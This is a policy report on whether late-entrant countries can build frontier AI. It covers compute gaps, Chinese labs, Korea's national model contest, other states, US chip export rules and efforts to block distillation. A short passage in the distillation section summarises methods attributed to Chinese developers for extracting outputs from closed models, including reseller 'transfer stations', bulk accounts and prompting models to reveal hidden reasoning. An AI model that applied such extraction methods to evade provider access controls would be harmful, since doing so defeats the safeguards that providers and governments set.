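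Analysts who favour export controls reach similar numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, on assumptions generous to Huawei. Buying compute is also far faster than making it. The same analysis estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, delivered in 2026, would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

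Huawei's Ascend chips are better value for running models than for training them. An Ascend 950DT, the version with more memory bandwidth, might cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. It offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write its answers. Huawei also partly compensates for its slower chips by connecting 384 of them into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This takes more electricity, which China can supply.

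Software is a second weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. DeepSeek's experience in 2025 supports this. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and the company still ran most of its service on Western hardware.

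Progress since then has been quick. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and train new ones. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Even if each chip were only half as fast as an H100, 50,000 of them would match 10,000 B200s on paper, which is more than enough to train such a model. The doubt is whether engineers could keep so many chips working together.

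Other late entrants can't count on this supply. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. For now, a country that loses access to Nvidia has no Chinese substitute.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better methods probably can't make up for a follower's shortage of compute. Leaders can copy a follower's published methods, and distillation, the one route that clearly favours followers, probably reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models and the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

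Chinese laboratories' results are the best argument on the other side. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1. Moonshot's models have repeatedly scored within three points of the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index on the day of their release. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, Z.ai gets much more from each parameter. Kaplan's disclosure also supports this argument, since a laboratory that can train a frontier model with under 10²⁶ operations owes much of its lead to methods that can spread to other laboratories.

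Both sides can be right, because the Chinese results are about following and Epoch AI's argument is about leading. The results show that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute can follow at a lag of several months. In the gap formula, such a laboratory needs only a high copying rate k. Leading requires r to exceed g, and no Chinese laboratory has yet stayed ahead of the American ones. If a Chinese laboratory repeatedly introduced the next big method first, that would be strong evidence against Epoch AI's view. Z.ai's design could be a small example, if the leaders did not already have it.

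Kaplan's figure is also limited as evidence for the poorer side because it covers only the final training of each model. Anthropic developed its methods through years of experiments on billions of dollars' worth of compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A late entrant could afford a final run of that size long before it could afford the research that made so small a run sufficient.

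Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed roughly constant so far, which would explain why the capability gap has too. It expects little narrowing over the next two to three years because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. It acknowledges that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning could make this forecast wrong. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

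Automated research could make the handicap worse. If AI agents did all of a laboratory's research, its supply of labour would also depend on compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a leader with ten times the compute would then progress ten times as fast as an equally skilled follower, up from 2.8 times when both have the same number of human researchers. The leader would also be running better agents. Agents don't yet do all the research, and followers can copy whatever the leaders publish or sell. Still, a country that buys enough chips for current methods may have too few to run the AI researchers that future methods require.

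## What China, Korea and other late entrants have achieved

China is the only late entrant whose developers have come within months of the frontier. Korea started its national project about two years after the first strong Chinese models appeared, so it is the closest test of whether a later entrant can do the same.

### China: from Meta's design to its own

In November 2023 DeepSeek released its first large language model, which had 67 billion parameters and followed the basic design of Meta's Llama. The same month 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, released a model that also used Llama's design, with some of the parts renamed. After other developers complained, the company promised to restore the names. Both companies imported the design but trained their own weights, much as Hyundai built tankers at home from Scottish drawings.

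DeepSeek changed the design within six months. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in the chip's memory and reads it back for each new one, which takes time and memory. DeepSeek V2, released in May 2024, stores a compressed version of this record. It also divides much of the network into "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run for each token, so the model does far less arithmetic than its size suggests. Google's researchers had worked on experts for years, but the compression method was DeepSeek's own. Moonshot used nearly the same design for Kimi K2 in July 2025. France's Mistral used a very similar one for Mistral Large 3 that December, two years after DeepSeek had itself borrowed a Western design.

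Moonshot has also combined borrowing with invention. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, and tested it on small models. Moonshot worked out how to keep Muon stable in larger ones. In February 2025 the company reported that Muon needed about half the usual compute, and it then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

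Kimi K3 takes the use of experts further and runs only 16 of its 896 for each token. It also changes how information travels along a text and between the network's layers. Moonshot credits these changes with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2, which appeared a year earlier, according to the launch post that Interconnects quotes. If the industry becomes about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 2.5-fold gain is only about half of a year's progress, counted in doublings. The comparison is loose, because the six-fold figure includes improvements in post-training that Moonshot's may leave out. Still, the gain looks like what a good laboratory needs to keep up, and it is too small by itself to suggest that Moonshot is pulling ahead.

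Domestic competition did much to push Chinese companies from borrowing to doing their own research. China had about 130 large language models by mid-2023. When DeepSeek offered V2 at a very low price, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent within weeks. Many companies dropped out, including 01.AI, which had given up training very large models by early 2025. The survivors had to find their own improvements, since every rival could download the same foreign models and read the same papers.

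Some of them also bought chips before American export controls began. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by the time the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made a modified chip for Chinese customers, the H800, which the United States also banned from sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

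China's universities supplied engineers in numbers no other late entrant can match. China had 515 million generative AI users by June 2025, by the official count, but its home market developed later than America's. Interconnects argues that this delay helped, because laboratories with few customers could use more of their scarce chips for training. That advantage is shrinking as demand grows.

### Could China lead?

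Chinese laboratories have raised far less money than their American competitors, and Interconnects offers two explanations for how well they do with it. One is that catching up is cheaper, because American companies put much of their effort into large steps with uncertain outcomes while a follower works on problems that someone has already solved. The other is that Chinese laboratories are better at turning money into models. The savings from following would shrink as the gap closed and vanish at the frontier, but a more efficient laboratory would keep its advantage there and could move ahead.

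A rough comparison with American companies that are also catching up suggests that some of Moonshot's efficiency is probably its own and not just a benefit of following. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, raised about $2 billion in 2025 and can buy any chip Nvidia sells. Interconnects judged its first model, Inkling, to be strong but not in the same class as Moonshot's K3. Moonshot's two-year head start accounts for some of the difference. But in July 2026 Interconnects also ranked Moonshot third among all developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google, which are older and much richer. If Moonshot's efficiency came only from following, these American companies should have done at least as well.

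Lambert, who writes the newsletter, concluded that K3 should make most people think China is more likely to lead outright soon. He argued that refining known methods can produce a stronger model than searching for the next breakthrough, just as a distilled student model sometimes outperforms its teacher. He still expected American companies to stay ahead because they can raise more capital.

The months since then support that expectation. Google, seventh in Lambert's July ranking, had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index by the end of October. Its money and chips let it recover in about three months, and no Chinese laboratory has as much of either. China has met the standards for using and for following, but it leads only among open-weight models, where the strongest American companies barely compete.

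### Korea's contest and the foreign parts

China's companies started with private money and borrowed whatever they found useful, while Korea's project began as a public contest whose rules limited borrowing. In August 2025 Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. They presented their first models in Seoul on December 30.

Critics began looking for foreign components almost immediately. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by China's Z.ai, citing close similarities between some of their internal parameters. Upstage invited experts to inspect its training records and showed that such similarities also occur between unrelated models, and the accuser apologised.

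The case against Naver was stronger. Its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers a language model can process, had weights almost identical to those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver acknowledged the borrowing and called it an ordinary engineering choice, since it had built the language model itself.

On January 15, 2026, the ministry eliminated two teams. NC AI had scored too low. Naver had scored high enough to advance, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent because it contained a foreign company's trained weights. The ministry then reopened one place in the contest, which the original rules had not provided for, and in February gave it to Motif Technologies, a start-up. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) partly attributes the project's reputation for unfairness to this rule change.

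Developers everywhere reuse vision encoders, and Naver could have replaced Alibaba's later, as Hyundai replaced its imported designs, but the ministry wanted independence from the start. Its rule makes teams practise pretraining, which they would not learn by adapting a foreign model, but it also makes them use scarce compute on parts that were available for free. Upstage, by contrast, had to prove only that its model's similarities to another were accidental. Comparing weights to judge independence can detect a copied component, but it gives little evidence of how much a team learned from foreign papers, code or model outputs.

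### The August round

Each remaining team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). At 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips could do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek's R1. Each team therefore had enough computing power for one serious training run, with little left for experiments.

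The ministry announced the results of the second evaluation on August 18. The scores below are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Team | Model | Score | The ministry's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | World-class technology, but weaker on usability |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Used in the web portal Daum; works with a Korean chip company |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Strong in mathematics and Korean; already in large-scale commercial use |
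| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Reliable, with good risk management |
| Leading foreign models that month | | 61 to 63 | |

Motif reached about three-quarters of the leaders' score and LG about half, against a target of 95 percent. The ministry said the gap to the best foreign models had narrowed since the first round, and the teams had improved. SK Telecom's model grew from 519 billion to 688 billion parameters and gained an average of 32 percentage points on 14 benchmarks (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). LG told 안 and 서 that its progress looked slow because it was learning to train much larger models, which it considered necessary to compete with the leaders.

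Yet Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released the same month and small enough to run on a laptop, scored 52, probably on the same version of the index. A Korean company that only wanted to use a capable model could have downloaded Qwen.

The ministry then eliminated Motif, whose model had the highest index score. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, a test by a public agency for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. Motif complained that its 16-point index lead over LG had shrunk to about four contest points, which is what multiplying index scores by 0.25 would produce. By that formula, even the best model in the world would have earned only about 16 of the 25 points. Motif's lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 contest points, while the best and worst user ratings were five points apart. The weighting therefore allowed a team well behind on the index to win on usability.

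Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). Motif said it was not trying to get back into the contest, but it requested detailed scores and asked whether users had rated the models without knowing who made them. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance.

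The dispute comes from the project's two aims. One was to follow the frontier, with a target of 95 percent of its level, and Motif was the best team by that measure. The other was to produce models that people in Korea could use. Most of the marks were for the second aim, on which a foreign open model might well have beaten all four teams. Nine days later Bae, the science minister, conceded that an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a field that changes every three to six months.

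The three remaining teams each received about 1,000 B200s for the second half of the year. An official put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

### Ten thousand chips and two programmes

The ministry no longer believes that this scale is enough. Ryu, the vice minister, said that handing out 1,000 chips at a time could not keep a team close to the frontier, and that aiming to compete with American companies on equal terms would be unrealistic. He thought a model nearly as good as China's best was possible (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

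The separate frontier programme is meant to achieve that. On December 2, 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and staff to begin work on a top-level model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). The government had announced a similar sum, 4.7 trillion won, in October. About 800 billion won will buy roughly a trillion tokens of high-quality data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The ministry planned to invite applications once the budget passed, choose the recipients around February and begin in March 2027.

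The state will buy shares in the venture so that the public can benefit if it succeeds, and private investors must contribute too. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies. That is about $12 billion, a quarter of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Park feared that the venture would give a few companies a monopoly and that the government would pressure others to pay for it. Bae said the ministry had first meant to give the work to the two finalists. It switched to an open competition because giving them ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

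The government wants to run both programmes, which Bae says serve different needs. The existing project will supply models for industry and public services, and the frontier programme will deal with cybersecurity threats and scientific problems that weaker models cannot solve. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) describes the plan as separating the development of advanced models from their use in industry. The government also argues that ending the first project would waste the people and skills it has built up. An industry official quoted by Nam said any new programme should build on the contest because companies have already invested heavily in it.

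The critics mostly object to duplication. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the government should consider upgrading the existing models and avoid paying twice for resources such as datasets. Others expect users to abandon the weaker model as soon as a stronger Korean one exists. The companies also face uncertainty, because the finalists may apply for the frontier programme but have no guaranteed place. 유 (2026) complained in an October newspaper column, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, that nobody knew what a company would gain by joining.

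The compute figures support the critics. Three teams with 1,000 chips each cannot do what one team with 3,000 can, and Ryu says the participating companies themselves asked for resources to be concentrated. China also spread its effort across many laboratories, but each used its own money, while Korea's teams share a single public budget.

The contest did, however, uncover a strong developer in Motif, which had a small research staff and was not among the first five teams but produced the strongest model within six months of joining. If the ministry had backed only one company in 2025, it would almost certainly have chosen a larger one. Holding a contest to find out who can build, then concentrating support on the winner, is sensible provided the second selection rewards the ability to build. Motif can apply again, since the frontier programme is open to companies outside the contest.

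Deployment is moving faster. Services built on Korean models will launch on December 15, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run them. The 2027 budget set aside 250 billion won for this "AI for All" programme, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve 10 million people a day. Korea will therefore use twice as many chips to run its models for the public as it has given any team to train one. The ministry is also training an existing Korean model on cybersecurity data and hopes to finish by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*.

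### France, the UAE, Japan, India and Taiwan

The Korean ministry said in August that Motif 3 was the highest-scoring model from any country other than the United States and China. Five other late entrants have tried different mixes of importing and building at home, and by the ministry's account none of them had a higher-scoring model.

France relied mainly on engineers who had worked for foreign companies. Mistral's three founders started the company in 2023 after working for Google DeepMind and for Meta's Paris laboratory, where two of them had helped to build Llama. French engineers thus gained skills at a foreign laboratory in Paris that Korean engineers never gained at foreign chip-assembly plants in Korea. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and published the weights. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion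 in the company. Mistral trains its own models and sells them to demanding customers, so France is following, though with a longer lag than China.

The UAE has bought both chips and researchers. In September 2023 its Falcon 180B was among the strongest open models in the world. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and MBZUAI's K2-V2, released more than two years later, took only about a quarter more. Chinese and American developers had advanced by then, and K2-V2, which would have led the open field in 2023, was one of many. Abu Dhabi can build a whole reasoning system at home, as it did with K2 Think V2, and has the money to follow the leaders more closely, but its largest data centres will mainly serve American tenants.

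Japan has spread public money among many developers but, like Korea, is now moving from many small grants to one large project. GENIAC, a government scheme that began in 2024, pays for compute, and the National Institute of Informatics trained a model with 172 billion parameters from scratch and published its training data. In March 2026 the internet company Rakuten released a model of about 700 billion parameters, developed with GENIAC's support, and users found from its configuration file that it was based on DeepSeek V3. Japan had no rule like Korea's against this. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company, with SoftBank among the backers, to build a trillion-parameter model.

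India comes closest to the classic sequence of importing first and building later. In May 2025 Sarvam AI released a model for Indian languages that it had made by post-training one of Mistral's. Nine months later, in February 2026, it presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on chips from the national programme, though it had trained small models before. The new models are useful in Indian languages but well short of the frontier. India has learned to build its own models, but it does not yet follow the frontier at a steady lag.

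Taiwan has kept to adapting foreign models. Its public TAIDE project has adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma for traditional Chinese. In March 2025 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn presented FoxBrain, a model based on Llama 3.1 and trained in about four weeks on 120 Nvidia chips. These models meet the standard for using, but Taiwan has not seriously tried to follow, because TSMC already earns far more from the AI boom than a Taiwanese model is likely to, and competes for the engineers who would build one.

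### The five conditions

In shipbuilding and semiconductors, late entrants needed willing sellers, access to machines, a product that changed predictably, demanding customers, and someone to cover the losses. No state has a predictable product in AI, because the important methods have changed every year or two. The table covers the other four conditions.

| State | Knowledge from abroad | Access to chips | Demanding customers | Cover for losses | Standard met |
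|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Papers, open models, distillation, returnees | Restricted; early stocks helped | Yes, through fierce rivalry | Large companies, investors, the state | Following |
| Korea | Papers and open models, but no foreign weights in the contest | Yes | Weak so far | State money; private share uncertain | Following, at a long lag |
| France | Founders from American-owned laboratories | Yes | Yes | Private investors | Following, at a long lag |
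| UAE | Foreign researchers, papers | Yes, under US licence | Weak | The state | Using; building at a distance |
| Japan | Open models, papers | Yes | Mixed | Large companies and the state | Using; building at a distance |
| India | Open models, then its own pretraining | Yes, but few | Large market, little money | Limited | Using; building at a distance |
| Taiwan | Open models | Yes | Few for models | Little demand for it | Using |

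China has the worst access to chips of the seven countries but the best models, so chip access does not explain the ranking. It is the only one with both many capable companies competing with each other and owners willing to fund years of losses. France also has demanding customers and patient investors, but only one capable company, while China has half a dozen. The sample is small, and China's size alone could explain much of its lead.

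Korean officials and academics are now discussing how to supply the missing customers. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should stop building its own chatbots and be the first customer for Korean AI companies, so that start-ups can show later buyers a record of delivery. Livanos's order gave Hyundai such a record, but he was free to refuse a late ship. Public contracts will help Korean developers only if agencies can choose a better foreign model when the Korean one performs poorly. Some companies are already looking for buyers abroad. In November Upstage agreed to work with Cohere, a Canadian developer, on models for governments and companies that want control over their AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026).

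### Should a late entrant build models at all?

Many analysts think that most late entrants would gain more by specialising. CSIS argues that Korea should aim to control components essential to other countries' technology, and gives SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory as the model. Nvidia designs its processors around this memory, so replacing it would mean redesigning chips, software and data centres. Korea's semiconductor exports rose 22 percent in 2025 to a record $173.4 billion, largely because of AI. The state's share of funding for the frontier programme equals about 2 percent of those exports, and a national model has no prospect of earning a comparable return.

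*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, argues for specialising in deployment. It rejects both copying the American and Chinese programmes and simply putting a local interface on foreign AI. It recommends that an Indian agency first define what a task requires, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that does the job with a safety margin. The paper argues that independence comes from being able to specify, run, inspect and adapt such systems. This standard for using AI is probably right for a health service or a school system. It works less well in cybersecurity, where the defender's model has to be good enough to counter the attacker's, so the requirement rises with the frontier.

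Specialising in chips has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't guarantee access to foreign models. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Korea and Taiwan lost access along with every other foreign country, although American AI depends on their memory and processors. CSIS sees the suspension as a reason for Korea to negotiate access rights in advance. That might work, but a country with no alternative has a weaker negotiating position. The suspension lasted only weeks, so nobody knows whether Korea or Taiwan would have used its leverage in a longer one.

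Korea can afford a frontier AI programme without giving up its memory business, and the engineers who train large models also learn what future chips must do. The shortage of experienced people is a bigger constraint than money. Kim Kee-eung, who heads a national AI research centre and teaches at KAIST, worries that the rush to catch up will leave too little for young researchers working on new methods. A programme that spends nearly all its money on chips and data could neglect the original research it will need most if it ever catches up.

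India, Taiwan and most smaller states would probably do better to use open models well and keep one modest team that can pretrain models, in case the supply of open models ends. Korea, France and Japan have enough engineers, money and industrial customers to try to catch up. Their governments should expect to fund the effort every year, and to judge it as much by the skills it builds as by benchmark scores.

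## What export controls can delay

A programme that needs new foreign chips every year works only while other countries keep selling them. Governments can stop these sales, but they can close some import channels far more easily than others.

| Channel | Who can close it | What the late entrant keeps | Common way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought chips | The US government, acting through Nvidia and a few other designers | Chips already delivered | Stockpiling and smuggling |
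| Rented chips | The data centre's owner, or a government with power over it | Models already trained | Renting through a middleman |
| Closed models | The company that runs the model | Answers already collected | Resold accounts |
| Returning researchers | Governments and employers, but only in part | What the returnees know | Training more people at home |
| Open weights and papers | Nobody, after publication | Everything | None needed |

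Chips are the easiest import to control because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. The owner of a closed model can also cut off a customer at any time, because the model runs on machines the owner controls. Visa rules and exit permits keep some researchers from moving and push others to return home. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back.

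tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and distillation. It also includes practice environments for reinforcement learning, which Chinese companies buy, and the help that American models give them. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a good deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

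In the gap formula, (g − r) / k, closing a channel lowers k, and a follower can respond by doing more research of its own, which raises r. In the example of a distillation cut-off, losing a third of k widens the gap from 8 points to 12. A follower that only copies would then have to gain 4.7 points a year from its own research to return to 8. A follower that already gains 12 points a year from its own research would need only 0.7 more to offset the same loss. Limits on copying therefore do little lasting harm to a developer that is already good at research, provided it still has the chips.

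### The rule on overseas data centres

By July 2026 China's advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could legally rent them abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that chips shipped to a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever that company is.

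A new rule that took effect on November 19 requires a seller to get a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to certain foreign companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau issued the rule without advance public comment, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

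The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Operators that already serve them have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get one. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. Large Chinese internet companies run such systems on chips that can also train language models, so data centre operators will have to find out what their customers use the chips for.

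Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's B200 does 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 36,000 units, so the threshold is about 333 B200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could do 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek's R1. A frontier run needs about 14,000 B200s.

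The bureau counts the chips at one data centre, or at several that share work over a network. If it treats unconnected operators separately, a Chinese developer could rent 300 chips from each of ten companies and stay under the threshold at each one. Chips split up this way would be poorly suited to training one very large model, but they could run many experiments. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the bureau adds up linked sites. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

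Middlemen make the rule harder to enforce. Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. The rule requires operators and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. The bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

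The Bureau of Industry and Security also formally cancelled its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for allies, and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and its cancellation removes the export category for model weights.

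### Blocking distillation

American companies control access to their models. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and it and OpenAI now try to detect distillation and block the accounts involved. In September 2026 the US government publicly supported them. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as distillers of American models, according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026).

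According to the advisory, some Chinese developers query the models through the companies' official programming interfaces. Others go through grey-market "transfer stations", buy premium subscriptions in bulk, or prompt the model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Each method requires a different defense. To block a reseller, a provider has to find out who is behind an account that looks like an ordinary customer's, and limits on heavy subscribers also affect honest ones.

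Anthropic intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Interception stops further copying, but a provider cannot take back answers it has already sent.

A block also works only if every good supplier takes part. The advisory listed four families of target models: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If even one of the four companies stays open to Chinese developers, they can use its models, as Hyundai turned to European shipbuilders when Japan's refused. Each company gains revenue from staying open, and distillers are often large customers. But distillers also build competing products, so the companies have a commercial reason to block them as well as a patriotic one.

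### The first weeks

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by late in the month. One source attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said the new limits on overseas compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas compute. The Business Times carried these statements from a Reuters report that cited unnamed people familiar with the companies. Neither company has confirmed them.

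Z.ai's delay is weak evidence about the chip rule's effects, because the rule was only a week old when the report appeared and operators already serving Chinese companies still had almost three months to apply for a licence. The distillation safeguards are a more plausible cause. But a model four times the size of GLM-5.4 could easily have been late anyway, since large training runs often go wrong.

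Moonshot's figure is a forecast of the interval between its releases if it loses all its overseas compute, which may not happen. A longer interval does not lengthen the lag by the same amount. Suppose each new model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the company's best model is ten months behind just before the next one arrives, and seven months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, the average rises to ten.

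Doubling the six-month interval therefore adds only three months to the average lag, as long as each model is still four months behind at launch. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other developers released strong models in between. Moonshot's six-month interval must leave out some of its releases, because those of April, July and October 2026 came about three months apart.

The only direct estimate of the lag comes from DeepSeek. In October, its researchers estimated that without distillation they would trail the best American models by nine months instead of three to six, according to The News International, which doesn't say how it learned this. In the gap formula, if r and g stay the same, this implies that distillation supplies between a third and two-thirds of DeepSeek's copying rate. That share is surprisingly large, since in February Anthropic attributed only 150,000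 exchanges to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may rely mostly on other companies' models, or the estimate may be a pessimistic guess.

Chinese models have trailed the frontier by as much as 14 months, so even a nine-month lag would not be unusual. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is too pessimistic given these figures, at least about companies that want only to follow the frontier.

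The rental market reacted sooner. The News International reported that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At late November's price, that sum would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, roughly eight times the threshold. The hourly price of a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres were asking American companies to replace Chinese customers. The price may have fallen for other reasons. But if American developers take over those chips, the rule will slightly help the leaders as well as slow the followers.

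### The case for controls

The best argument for chip controls is that a late entrant has no good substitute for compute. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer that lost half its compute would do research about 27 percent more slowly and would need 76 percent more researchers of equal skill to make up the difference. Huawei can't make up the shortfall in chips, because its output this year is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

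Chip controls also work where limits on copying have the least effect, because a follower with better research depends less on the leaders' answers but just as much on chips. The follower that gains 12 points a year from its own research trails by 8. If that research slowed by 27 percent, the gain would fall to 8.8 points a year, and the gap would grow to nearly 11 points after a year and eventually to 21. The same slowdown would widen the gap only from 8 points to about 10 for a follower that gains 7 points a year from its own research.

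Moonshot's and Z.ai's expectations support this argument. If their engineers could easily replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, losing the Nvidia chips would be unlikely to double the time between releases. The companies may have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning sympathy and subsidies in Beijing, but Moonshot also has reason to reassure its investors.

Delay may matter more if AI speeds up AI research, because each month of lag would then mean a larger gap in ability. A nine-month lag is about 10 points when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and 21 points at twice that pace. The lag in months would also grow if the follower's research sped up less because its AI researchers were older models running on fewer chips. A few months' delay before the acceleration could therefore lead to a much longer one afterwards.

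This argument depends on the leaders keeping their research agents to themselves. If they sell the agents, or if open models good enough to do research appear a few months later, followers will speed up too. But followers would still be short of chips to run them, so chip controls look better than model controls in either case.

### Huawei's home market

Critics reply that the controls help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Chinese developers that can buy or rent Nvidia chips usually prefer them, so Huawei has trouble winning customers and getting engineers to write software for its chips. Controls solve both problems by removing Huawei's strongest competitor.

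Huawei chips held up DeepSeek's training in 2025, but by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving live users on them. TechNode reported that DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Other companies can now use that code instead of solving the same problems themselves, which reduces one of the chips' main disadvantages.

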